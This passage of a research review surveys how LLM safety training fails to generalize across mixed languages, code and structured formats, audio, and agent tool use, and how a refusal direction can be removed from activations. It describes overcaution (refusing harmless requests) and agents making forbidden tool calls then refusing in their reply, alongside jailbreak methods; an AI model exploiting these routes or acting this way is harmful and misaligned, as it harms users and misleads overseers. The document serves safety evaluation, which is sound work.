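| Model | Information given | Correct on safe | Correct on unsafe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Image, sound and text | 58% | 71% | 64% |
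| | True conditions | 41% | 100% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Image, sound and text | 73% | 56% | 65% |
| | True conditions | 27% | 98% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Image, sound and text | 68% | 43% | 55% |
| | True conditions | 31% | 99% | 65% |

The models then recognized almost every unsafe scenario, but they also called most of the safe ones unsafe. Average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points in two models and fell slightly in the third. The models seem to have treated any list of worrying details as proof of danger, even when one condition showed that the situation was safe. Training that only encouraged refusal would strengthen this tendency.

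## Tests of finished models on mixed languages

Safety training probably has to work on requests written entirely in each of two languages before it can work on requests that mix them. Researchers have tested whether it transfers between separate languages using safety training they controlled. Tests on mixed languages have mostly used finished models, whose training data the testers can't see.

### Transfer from one language to another

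*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* started with 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the open model Llama 3.1 in which other developers had deliberately disabled refusal. The researchers used direct preference optimization to teach both models to refuse again, using a new dataset called RefusEU. It has 2,889 training examples and 1,400 test requests in each of 12 European languages, and the preferred reply is always a refusal.

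The table gives harmful compliance rates averaged over six languages with plenty of online text (English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese) and six with less (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

| Safety training | 8B, more text | 8B, less text | 70B, more text | 70B, less text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal disabled) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
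| English | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six languages with more text | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training on English examples alone cut harmful compliance by more than 90% in both models. The larger model still complied with 13.5% of harmful requests in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian, and training on all 12 languages cut those rates to 0.7% and 1.5%. That run used 12 times as many examples, but the number of examples probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement, because training on the six languages with more text used six times as many examples as English alone and still left a compliance rate of 11.1% in Slovenian.

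The smaller model's compliance rate over all 12 languages was slightly better after training on English examples (2.5%) than on the full set (3.5%). This may be partly because it often stopped replying in the user's language. After English-only training, the share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. This doesn't raise the compliance rate, since a refusal in English still counts as a refusal.

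Transfer also depended on the training language. With 2,889 training examples per run, the smaller model had an average compliance rate of 3.5% after training on French, close to the English result, and 20.8% after training on Latvian. The model trained on Latvian complied with 8.1% of Latvian requests but 35.0% of English ones, while the model trained on English complied with only 6.2% of Latvian requests.

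These experiments probably overstate how well refusal transfers in ordinary development. The original Llama models had already been through safety training, so the new examples may have revived refusals in other languages instead of creating them. The training and test requests also came from the same automated process. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama, with its refusals intact, complied with 34.6% of the Latvian requests, far more than the version retrained on English examples, and a likely reason is that the retrained version had already seen requests in this style. All 12 languages use the Latin alphabet, so the results are weak evidence about transfer to Korean or Arabic.

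### Early tests with up to ten languages

Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, were among the first to test safety on sentences that mix languages. They rewrote 315 harmful requests to combine words from as many as ten languages each, nearly eight on average, and sent them to ten models. For six of the models, they also report compliance with the same requests in English, Chinese, Korean and Javanese. The last column of the table gives the composition gap, in percentage points, measured against whichever of those four languages had the highest compliance.

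| Model | English | Worst of four languages | Mixed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4% | 19.0% | 29.5% | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 21.0% | 26.0% | 5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 13.4% | 3.2% | −10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% | 28.6% | 33.6% | 5 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5% | 41.1% | 46.7% | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1% | 37.2% | 43.2% | 6 |

The paper's headline claim is that mixing produced 46.7% more successful attacks than English. Its figures for these six models show a bigger increase, from an average of 14.2% to 30.4%. But English is the wrong baseline for measuring the effect of mixing, because in four of the five models with a positive gap, most of the increase over English appeared with Javanese alone. The true gaps could be smaller than those in the table, since one of the other six languages in the mixture might produce more successful attacks than Javanese. With 315 requests,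 only the gap for GPT-3.5 clearly exceeds the margin of error for independent samples, though five of the six gaps are positive.

Differences in comprehension further weaken the comparison. Llama 3 understood 78% of the mixed requests but only 55% of the Javanese ones, and Qwen 1.5 understood 85% and 68%. If the models complied only with requests they understood, then Llama 3 complied with 43% of the mixed requests it understood and 52% of the Javanese ones. For Qwen the figures are 55% and 60%. On this measure neither model complied more often with mixed requests, so their higher overall compliance with those requests could reflect better comprehension. The same calculation makes GPT-3.5 look worse, with 45% compliance for mixed requests and 28% for Javanese ones.

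Claude 3 Sonnet was the only model that did better on mixed requests than on its worst single language. Yoo and colleagues suspected that Anthropic had trained it on some of the same requests, since most of them came from a dataset Anthropic had published. Such training could explain the low rate in English, but not why the model complied with 13.4% of the Korean requests and only 3.2% of the mixed ones. About a fifth of the words in the mixed requests were English, which may have made the requests easier to recognize.

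In further tests on GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance rose with the number of languages in the mixture and with the share of languages that have little online text. These two effects are hard to separate completely, because a larger mixture is more likely to include a language that the model handles badly. Even mixtures of two languages, which are much closer to how people write, produced more compliance than single languages did.

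Song, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Blending*, reported larger increases. They tested mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, using 120 openly harmful requests and 55 languages. In the 12 languages they tested separately, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe replies ranged from 0% to 5.8%. With mixed languages, it averaged over 22% and reached 40% for the worst combination. For GPT-3.5, the highest rate was 15.8% with a single language and 67% with a mixture.

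However, Song and colleagues also told the models to answer in mixed languages. Their follow-up tests showed that the mixed request and the mixed answer both contributed to the failures, so the main results overstate the effect of mixed input. Llama 3 8B gives some idea of the effect of mixed input alone, because it couldn't follow the instruction and answered only in English. On three language mixtures, 12% to 14% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 2% to 4% in the three single languages tested. For the larger Llama model, the rates were 15% to 28% on the same mixtures and 6% to 12% in the single languages.

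The composition gap can be calculated for one pair, English and Chinese, because Song and colleagues tested the two languages separately as well as together. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe replies to 2.5% of the requests in Chinese, the worse of the two languages, and to 30.0% of the mixed requests, a gap of 27.5 percentage points. For GPT-4o, a newer model from the same company, the rates were 3.3% and 4.2%, a difference of one request. GPT-4o thus had almost no gap on this common pair, even when asked for a mixed answer, but it did badly on many other combinations.

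Song and colleagues' automated scoring adds some uncertainty to their results. They translated each reply into English and scored it with Perspective API, which was built mainly to detect toxic comments and could miss harmful instructions in polite language. They found that the number of unsafe replies tended to peak at around four languages, and that with more than five, GPT-3.5 sometimes translated the request instead of answering it. Yoo and colleagues found the most compliance with all ten languages, so the relationship between the number of languages and safety depends on the test.

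### Distress and threats in Roman Urdu

Both of these tests used mixtures that hardly anyone would write. In *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, Jamil and Rafi (2026) used Roman Urdu, which is Urdu in Latin letters and is common in informal messages. They wrote inputs with the same meaning in English, in a mixture of English and Roman Urdu, and in Roman Urdu alone, then tested seven models. The inputs covered passive suicidal ideation (a wish to be dead without a plan to act on it), psychological distress, threats, and coercion or emotional manipulation.

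The models were consistently worse at detecting these problems in the mixed and Roman Urdu versions than in English. They did worst on passive suicidal ideation. Because detection also declined in Roman Urdu alone, mixing can't be the only cause, and unfamiliar spelling may contribute.

The failure also differs from those most safety tests measure. A person who expresses a wish to be dead may not be asking for anything a model should refuse. A safe reply depends on noticing the distress, which people often express indirectly and through idioms. Training on requests for dangerous instructions may not help much with this, even if refusals transfer well between languages. Jamil and Rafi found that instruction-tuned models and models capable of reasoning did better, so mixed or transliterated text doesn't seem to make the weakness unavoidable.

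### Spoken requests in two languages

Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) ran a more informative test in *SpeechJBB*, with natural-sounding language pairs and harmless requests for comparison. They translated 100 harmful and 100 harmless English requests into French, German, Italian and Spanish, then produced a mixed version for each of the ten possible language pairs. About half the words in a mixed request came from each language. A native or near-native speaker of all five languages checked the requests, and a speech synthesizer read them aloud in a single voice.

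Nine models that accept audio then answered the requests. GPT-4.1 sorted their replies to harmful requests into refusals, compliance and off-topic replies. The table shows averages over the nine models.

| Request and reply | One language | English and another language | Two languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.8% |
| Harmful, off-topic reply | 2.0% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
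| Harmful, complied | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% |
| Harmless, refused | 24.6% | 24.8% | 27.3% |
| Harmless, off-topic reply | 4.6% | 7.4% | 16.7% |
| Harmless, complied | 70.9% | 67.6% | 55.7% |

Language pairs that included English made little difference to harmful compliance. Pairs without English raised it by 4.5 points, but this understates the damage to refusal, because the refusal rate fell by nearly 12 points and most of the lost refusals became off-topic replies. Harmful compliance rose even though the models became less able to carry out harmless requests, which would be expected to lower harmful compliance too. The models refused harmful requests 57 points more often than harmless ones on single languages, but only 42 points more often on pairs without English.

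### How much of the rise comes from mixing

The rise of 4.5 points isn't a composition gap, because the single-language average includes English. Ceccatelli and colleagues found that English was typically the safest language, so leaving it out would raise the baseline. Let E be the average compliance rate in English and N the average in the other four languages. Then

(E + 4N)/5 = 16.4

If English is no worse than average, N is at least 16.4%. If the models complied with no English requests at all, N would be 20.5%. Each of the four languages appears in three of the six pairs without English, so N is also the average rate for the components of those pairs. The worse language in a pair has a rate at least as high as the pair's average. The average composition gap therefore satisfies

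gap ≤ 20.9 − N

which puts it at no more than 4.5 points, and no more than 0.4 points if E is zero.

For the four pairs that include English, the same reasoning gives gap ≤ 17.0 − N, or at most 0.6 points. If the English rate is below about 14%, the average gap for these pairs is negative. So adding English to a sentence in another language did no measurable harm on average, and may have made the models safer than they were with the other language alone.

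The next table shows the calculation for each model. The last column is the highest possible average composition gap, in percentage points, for the six pairs without English, assuming that English was no worse than that model's average.

| Model | One language | English and another | Two others | Highest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7% | 2.6% | 7.9% | 5 |
| Gemma 3n | 4.6% | 3.8% | 14.2% | 10 |
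| Qwen3-Omni | 5.2% | 7.3% | 12.3% | 7 |
| GPT-4o audio | 6.8% | 7.8% | 16.8% | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% | 7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.6% | 24.0% | 27.8% | 4 |
| Gemma 4 | 24.2% | 29.8% | 33.0% | 9 |
| SALMoNN | 24.8% | 19.5% | 10.7% | −14 |
| Voxtral | 46.8% | 47.8% | 49.8% | 3 |

For two models, the averages are enough to show that mixing did some harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average baseline would be highest if a single language other than English caused all of its failures on single-language requests. Its compliance rate in that language would then be 13.6%, five times the average. That language would be the worse component in three of the six pairs, and the worse component in the other three would have a rate of zero, so the average baseline would be 6.8%. Gemini scored 7.9% on the mixed requests, so the average gap is at least 1 point. For Gemma 3n it is at least 2.7 points.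 For the other models, the averages don't rule out that weak individual languages account for the whole rise.

The gaps vary between language pairs, so an average can hide a large gap in one pair. Even so, the upper limits are well below the gaps of 21 to 45 points that Pan and colleagues found in some models when they combined text, pictures and speech. The comparison is loose because the models and requests differ, but combining two well-supported European languages seems to be a milder change than combining modalities.

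### SALMoNN and the limits of the scoring

Eight of the nine models refused fewer harmful requests when they heard two languages other than English. SALMoNN refused more, 84.3% compared with 72.0% for single languages, and its harmful compliance fell by more than half. It also carried out 12.7% of harmless requests, down from 27.6%, and refused 69.2% of them. On a separate test of ordinary speech transcription, it scored 3.8 out of 100, while most of the other models scored above 80. SALMoNN seems to have refused much of what it heard while understanding little of it, so it probably didn't become better at recognizing harm in mixed speech.

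SALMoNN also lowers the averages. Without it, average harmful compliance is 15.3% for single languages, 16.7% for language pairs that include English, and 22.2% for pairs that don't.

Poor comprehension can't explain every model's failures. Voxtral answered 73% of spoken mathematics problems correctly and was second only to Gemini 2.5 Pro at identifying the topic of a recording, yet it complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. But these tests used one language at a time, so they don't show how well the models understood mixed speech. The synthesizer also pronounced both languages in a pair with the accent of the main one, which may have made some words harder to recognize.

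The scores for pairs without English are the least reliable. Two native speakers of English, German and Italian checked 180 of GPT-4.1's decisions. They agreed with it 92.2% of the time on pairs with English, but only 76.7% of the time on German and Italian, the one pair without English that they checked. They also disagreed with each other most often on that pair. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a reply complied or was off topic. Refusals were hardly ever confused with compliance, so the 12-point fall in refusals is firmer evidence than the 4.5-point rise in compliance.

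As a simple remedy, Ceccatelli and colleagues also instructed the models to work out the most likely request in clear English and consider its intent before answering. Harmful compliance, averaged over single and mixed languages, fell in seven of the nine models, including Voxtral, where it dropped from 48.3% to 21.8%. But every model also carried out fewer harmless requests. GPT-4o improved by only 1.4 points on harmful requests and began refusing 89.3% of harmless ones. Turning mixed input into English therefore doesn't restore safe behaviour if the model then refuses most harmless requests too.

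### Confused replies that count as safe

A test with only two categories, safe and unsafe, would have hidden the off-topic replies in SpeechJBB. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a report on a 2026 community project, gives a clearer example. Volunteers wrote harmful requests that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian and sent them to Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model. With only two categories, 96% of the model's replies counted as safe, but only 66% were refusals. Another 30% were confused replies, in which the model answered in the wrong language, treated the request as something to translate, or wrote incoherent text.

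About 4% of the replies were therefore harmful. That rate could reach 34% if a later version understood the confusing requests and complied with all of them. The volunteers don't claim that the confused replies were unsafe, and they could not predict how the model would have responded if it had understood.

The same project fine-tuned the model on harmful English examples and found that as few as 50 could weaken its safety on mixed requests. The size of the effect depended heavily on the training settings. Confused replies rose to about 45%, so a two-way score would be even less informative after fine-tuning.

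These results are preliminary. The volunteers had limited computing power, focused on a small set of cases and describe the work as unfinished. They also don't give comparable figures for requests in Hindi, Romanian or English alone, so it isn't clear how much of the confusion came from mixing languages.

### What unknown training data leave open

These tests cannot show whether a finished model generalized from single languages to mixtures or learned from mixed examples, because the training data are unknown. If a model refuses harmful mixed-language requests about as often as single-language ones, refusal may have carried over, or the developer may have included mixed requests in safety training. A large gap could appear even in a model trained on mixed requests, if there were too few of them or they covered the wrong subjects.

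Finished models have very likely seen some mixed-language text in training. *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), a review of research on transfer between mixed-language and single-language data, describes mixed-language data as scarce, but text collected from the web will include some of the mixing common on social media. The review also lists several methods that add artificial code-switched text to training to improve a model's performance in languages with little data. A developer who used one of these methods only to improve performance could also make refusals carry over better.

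Developers may also have trained their models on the English originals of the test requests, since those behind SpeechJBB and those Yoo and colleagues used come from public collections. A model might then refuse a mixed-language version because it recognizes the remaining English words, without having learned to refuse unfamiliar requests in mixed languages. Commercial services can also have separate filters that block a request before it reaches the model or a reply before it reaches the user, and testers can't always tell whether a refusal came from a filter or the model.

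Another limitation is that the commercial models in SpeechJBB, GPT-4o audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind the leading models of late 2026. A gap can change a lot from one model to another, as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on English and Chinese, but that comparison doesn't show whether better pretraining, more safety data or direct training on mixed requests caused the change.

The RefusEU experiments had the control that these tests lack, but none of their requests mixed languages. A direct test would give two copies of one model the same safety training in two separate languages, add code-switched examples for only one copy, and compare both on the same mixed requests. Attribution analysis, which estimates how much each word in a prompt affects the reply, could then help explain any difference. Researchers would also need to check the pretraining data for mixed text, because a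 model may have learned from it to treat two languages in one sentence as ordinary, even if its safety training included no mixed examples.

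## Tests of finished models on code, structured data and nested formats

A request can also appear inside program code, a table, a web page's markup or a file quoted within another file. Such an input is usually a form mixture, because an ordinary sentence could express the same request just as clearly. Unlike a second language, a format suggests a task. People normally want an unfinished program completed, an empty column filled in and a document in the wrong format converted. A model that starts on the task may not evaluate the content at all. Mismatched generalization and competing objectives can then occur together.

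A task that is harmless in itself can lead a model to produce harmful output, even in plain prose. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave nine models 1,357 harmful passages with nine such tasks. On average, the models produced harmful output for 51% of the passages when asked to translate them and 40% when asked to summarize them, but only 7% when asked to write new posts on the same topic. Newer models were not always safer. Across the nine tasks, GPT-5.2 produced harmful output an average of 36% of the time, compared with 22% for GPT-4 Turbo.

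Some of that output may be acceptable, since the user already has the harmful text, a content moderator might need it translated, and a classifier that flags the original will probably flag a faithful translation too. Telling models to check the text for safety first substantially reduced the harmful output, so they could often detect the problem when instructed to look for it.

### Code inputs in 2024

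*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 520 harmful requests rewritten as programs to complete. The researchers made three versions and ranked them by how much they differed from ordinary prose. The table shows harmful compliance rates as judged by GPT-4, which agreed with human raters 95% of the time.

| Model | Closest to prose | Intermediate | Furthest from prose |
|---|---|---|---|
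| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude 1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 93% | 93% | 82% |

Average compliance rose from 51% to 68% to 78%, and Ren and colleagues concluded that safety training generalizes less well the further an input is from natural language. Results for individual models support this less clearly. Only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 complied more often at both steps. At the second step, compliance rose by about 50 percentage points in each of these three models and fell in the other five. Ren and colleagues found that the weaker models often misread the task in the most unusual version. Moving further from natural language may therefore weaken both refusal and comprehension, so compliance rises only while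 the model can still understand the request.

Smaller tests with 50 requests fit the claim about distance better. When some of the instructions were in ordinary language instead of code, compliance with the version closest to prose fell from 12% to 2% in GPT-4 Turbo and from 24% to 2% in Claude 2. Switching from Python to Go raised compliance to 40% in GPT-4 Turbo and 74% in Claude 2. Ren and colleagues suggested that models are less safe in Go because it is rarer in training data. But Claude 2 also complied with 72% of the requests in C++, which they count as a popular language, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

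They also suspected that training on code teaches models to prioritize completing a program over judging its purpose. CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 trained further on code, complied with 93% of the requests closest to prose, compared with 40% for Llama 2 of the same size. This result fits their explanation, but the further training could also have weakened CodeLlama's refusals in general.

The two models with a plain-text baseline, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, fulfilled none of the 50 requests in plain text, with or without harmless code alongside. With the intermediate code version, they fulfilled 32% and 36% respectively. So putting the request into the code weakened refusal in these models, while adding harmless code to a plain-text request did not.

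These figures are upper limits on the composition gap, because there is no compliance rate for requests expressed entirely in code. The programs also changed the task and the form of the answer, so the rise can't be attributed to the input format alone.

### Retests on newer models

In *CodeMimicry*, Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) tested Ren and colleagues' method on eight newer models. Compliance averaged 28% but varied widely by model: 62% for Llama 3.1 70B, 44% for Llama 3.3 70B, 36% for GPT-4o, 34% for GPT-4.1, 20% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6% for GPT-5 chat and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The set-up may have differed from the original, so the size of the improvement since 2024 is uncertain.

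Newer code inputs, which an automated system could revise up to five times, still succeeded on at least 90% of requests with each of the eight models, so these models' safety training doesn't cover code in general. Developers may have trained their models on inputs like the published ones, which would lower compliance with those inputs but leave other uses of code exposed. Similarly, *StructTransform* (2025) found that safety on inputs in JSON, a common format for structured data, did not carry over well to SQL, a database query language. None of the eight retested models is among the leading ones of late 2026.

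Nested formats have been studied less carefully. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) reports that two models that write by gradually refining a whole passage often comply with harmful requests placed inside another structure. The result covers only one level of nesting, so it leaves open whether a request in a table within a file is harder to refuse than one in the table alone. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, includes requests for code-formatted answers, but its requests are not matched across formats, so they can't be used to calculate a composition gap.

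### Changes of form that make little difference

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, used the matched design that most code studies lack. They wrote each of 370 harmful requests in five forms: the English original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They gave the same texts to five models. The forms vary wording and language rather than file format, but they include English and Chinese separately as well as mixed, so the composition gap can be calculated. The table gives it in percentage points.

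| Model | English | Chinese | Mixed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 7.3% | −6 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.3% | −2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 7.8% | 6.5% | −8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 19.2% | −1 |

No model had a positive gap, and no single form was the most dangerous for every model. Only six of the 20 comparisons with the English original were statistically significant. Five of those showed less harmful compliance, and the other, GPT-4o mini in Chinese, showed more.

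The averages were stable even though replies to individual requests changed, so new failures can occur even when the composition gap is zero. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests got a safe reply in their original form but an unsafe one in at least one other form. Chance variation is unlikely to be the cause, because two of the models produced no new failures when sent the original requests five times. In a separate set of harmless prompts, 6% to 18% went from answered to refused.

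Combining changes of form can also lower harmful compliance simply by making a request unreadable. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) gave five small models 300 harmful requests in plain text and in six altered forms. Average compliance was 22.9% in plain text and 20.3% with emoji added. It fell to 2.4% in a form that combined several character-level changes, but the models misunderstood 34.5% of the requests in that form. Of the 343 cases where a model gave a harmful answer in plain text, the model misunderstood the combined form in 235 and replied safely in only 65.

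The combined form scores about 20 points lower than plain text, mostly because the models understood less. The averages also depend heavily on Mistral 7B, which produced 85% of the harmful replies in the study. When the requests were encoded as text inside a plain instruction, the models misunderstood 65.6% of them and fulfilled almost none.

Tests of unusual formats need harmless requests too. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that a 99% refusal rate on harmful encoded requests for Llama 3.1 8B could mean either that the model recognizes the harm or that it refuses anything encoded. Automated scoring can also make a model look less safe than it is. The study's binary judge labeled 61% to 70% of harmless plain-text prompts as successful attacks because it was detecting whether the model had refused.

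Models also wrongly refuse some harmless code requests. *PurpCode* (2025), a project on safer code generation, measured this with two sets of harmless prompts (750 and 589) that resemble requests for cyberattacks. Its own 32-billion-parameter model answered over 90% of them appropriately and refused fewer than OpenAI's o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The prompts were chosen for their suspicious subjects, so the refusals may be due more to alarming words than to the code format.

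### From chat to agent work

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as by searching a database, editing a file or sending a message. The model receives the developer's instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and any files or tool results as a single context. It has to decide whether to carry out a request when the surrounding text is about how to do so. It must also determine which instructions to follow, because a retrieved file may contain commands. An attack that relies on such commands is called prompt injection.

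*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison. Eight open models received the same harmful requests as the setting changed in steps. The table shows their refusal rates in four settings: ordinary chat, instructions to act as an agent but no tools, visible tools but an instruction to reply in text, and an instruction to use the tools.

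| Model | Chat | Agent instructions | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
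| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

The agent instructions alone barely changed average refusal, which was 92% in chat and 94% with the instructions. Refusal fell to 77% once the models were given the tools and to 53% when they were told to use them. The size of the fall from 94% to 77% is uncertain because a classifier scored the first two settings, while a search for the relevant tool calls scored the other two. The fall from 77% to 53% doesn't have this problem because both settings were scored the same way.

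Tool descriptions contain no harmful request by themselves, so chat is the only sensible pure baseline. If every reply that was not a refusal counts as compliance, the gaps range from 16 points for Gemma-4-12B to 84 for Llama-3.1-8B. Chat results predicted these gaps poorly. Qwen3-32B refused slightly more often than Gemma-4-12B in chat but far less often as an agent. On the margin scale from the earlier example of weaknesses that add up, tool use lowered Qwen3-32B's margin by about 4.3 units and Gemma-4-12B's by only 1.4.

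The layout of the tool descriptions may explain much of the effect. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% of the same requests as an agent. They then measured how well an internal signal associated with refusal separated harmful requests from harmless ones:

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 |
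| Chat, lengthened to match the agent input | 0.916 |
| Agent, tool descriptions in the usual JSON layout | 0.740 |
| Agent, same descriptions in plain text | 0.885 |
| Agent, JSON layout with nonsense words | 0.776 |

Rewriting the descriptions in plain text restored most of the separation, but removing their meaning while keeping the layout restored little. Two other models showed the same pattern. This may be because training in tool use repeatedly pairs this layout with taking action, so the layout itself becomes a cue to act.

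Pan and colleagues used this finding to build a safeguard that first judges each request alongside plain-text tool descriptions, then gives the agent the normal descriptions if the request seems safe. Across four models, it raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6% and cut the success rate of prompt injections from 25.6% to 2.5%. Broomfield and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar safeguard for chat that rewrites unusual inputs as plain English before the model answers.

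### Refusing in words and in actions

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models acting as agents carry out the particular requests they refuse in chat, which overall refusal rates don't show. It used 384 matched sets of harmful prompts for each of five open models. Of the prompts a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call in the matching agent version. However, the agent versions named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting.

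A low failure rate did not always mean good judgement. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the developer's instructions cut the failure rate from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B.

A model can also make a forbidden tool call and then refuse the request in its final reply. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, observed this in all six commercial and open models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with safety reminders, it happened 219 times. In some of these cases, the model may have looked up data before deciding to refuse. A lookup would still matter if it exposed private records, and a call that sent money or deleted a file would matter more.

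How people phrase a request can matter more once a model has tools. In *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) wrote harmful Korean requests in six forms that differed in features such as politeness and authority. Three Qwen3 models gave no unsafe responses without tools, but with tools all three committed safety violations, most often when the request sounded urgent.

Safety training on text can carry over to tool calls, though not reliably. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained several small models to refuse in text and checked whether they also stopped making harmful search calls. In three combinations of model and training method, harmful calls fell and the model kept the harmless behaviour that was tested. The training damaged other models. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests too, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repetitive, broken output. The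 researchers ran each experiment only once, so the successes are preliminary.

Turning a model into an agent doesn't always make it less safe. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared scientific agents with the models they were built on. DrugAgent raised harmful compliance by 70 points with one underlying model, while CACTUS lowered GPT-5.2's compliance from 56% to 36% on requests that an automated attacker had reworded. On direct requests with the newer GPT-6 Luna, DrugAgent complied less often than the model alone (1.3% compared with 2.7%), even though it also explicitly refused less often (8.7% compared with 46.0%). Most of the lost refusals therefore became replies that neither refused nor gave harmful help.

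## What happens inside the model

A model can fulfil a harmful mixed request because it doesn't recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm and still doesn't refuse. Testers who only count harmful replies can't tell these failures apart. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a safety audit of vision-language models, separates them by judging separately whether each reply shows awareness of the danger and whether it withholds help. Mentioning the risk but helping anyway is informed compliance, while declining without showing awareness of the danger is a blind refusal.

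A model may detect a danger that its reply doesn't mention, so researchers also study its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes an input. Measuring activations requires access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open models.

### The refusal direction

The idea of a refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave 13 open models 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the activations just after each request, before the reply began. For a given layer and position, the direction is

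r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

If activations had only two numbers and the means were (5, 2) and (1, 2), r would be (4, 0), and only the first number would distinguish the two kinds of request. Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Each layer and position gives a different candidate for r, and Arditi and colleagues chose the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests.

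They then removed the part of the activations that pointed along r, and the models answered harmful requests that they normally refused. When they added r instead, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

These interventions show that the direction affects refusal. Much of the other evidence is only correlational. For example, researchers train probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's activations whether a request is harmful. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the relevant information, but the model may not use it.

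Recognizing harm and refusing a request also seem to be partly separate inside models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in one multilingual model, the direction marking harm was almost perpendicular to the change that accompanied a refusal. The absolute cosine between them was at most 0.10, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel.

Different inputs can disrupt different stages. *HARC* (2026), a paper on making refusals more robust, found that one well-known jailbreak weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. The code format tested by Ren and colleagues weakened both signals and produced activations much like those from harmless requests. So the code format seems to impair the model's recognition of harm as well as its refusal.

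### How far languages share the direction

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the requests into 13 other languages. Removing the refusal direction they computed from English made models comply with harmful requests much more often in the other languages too. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well.

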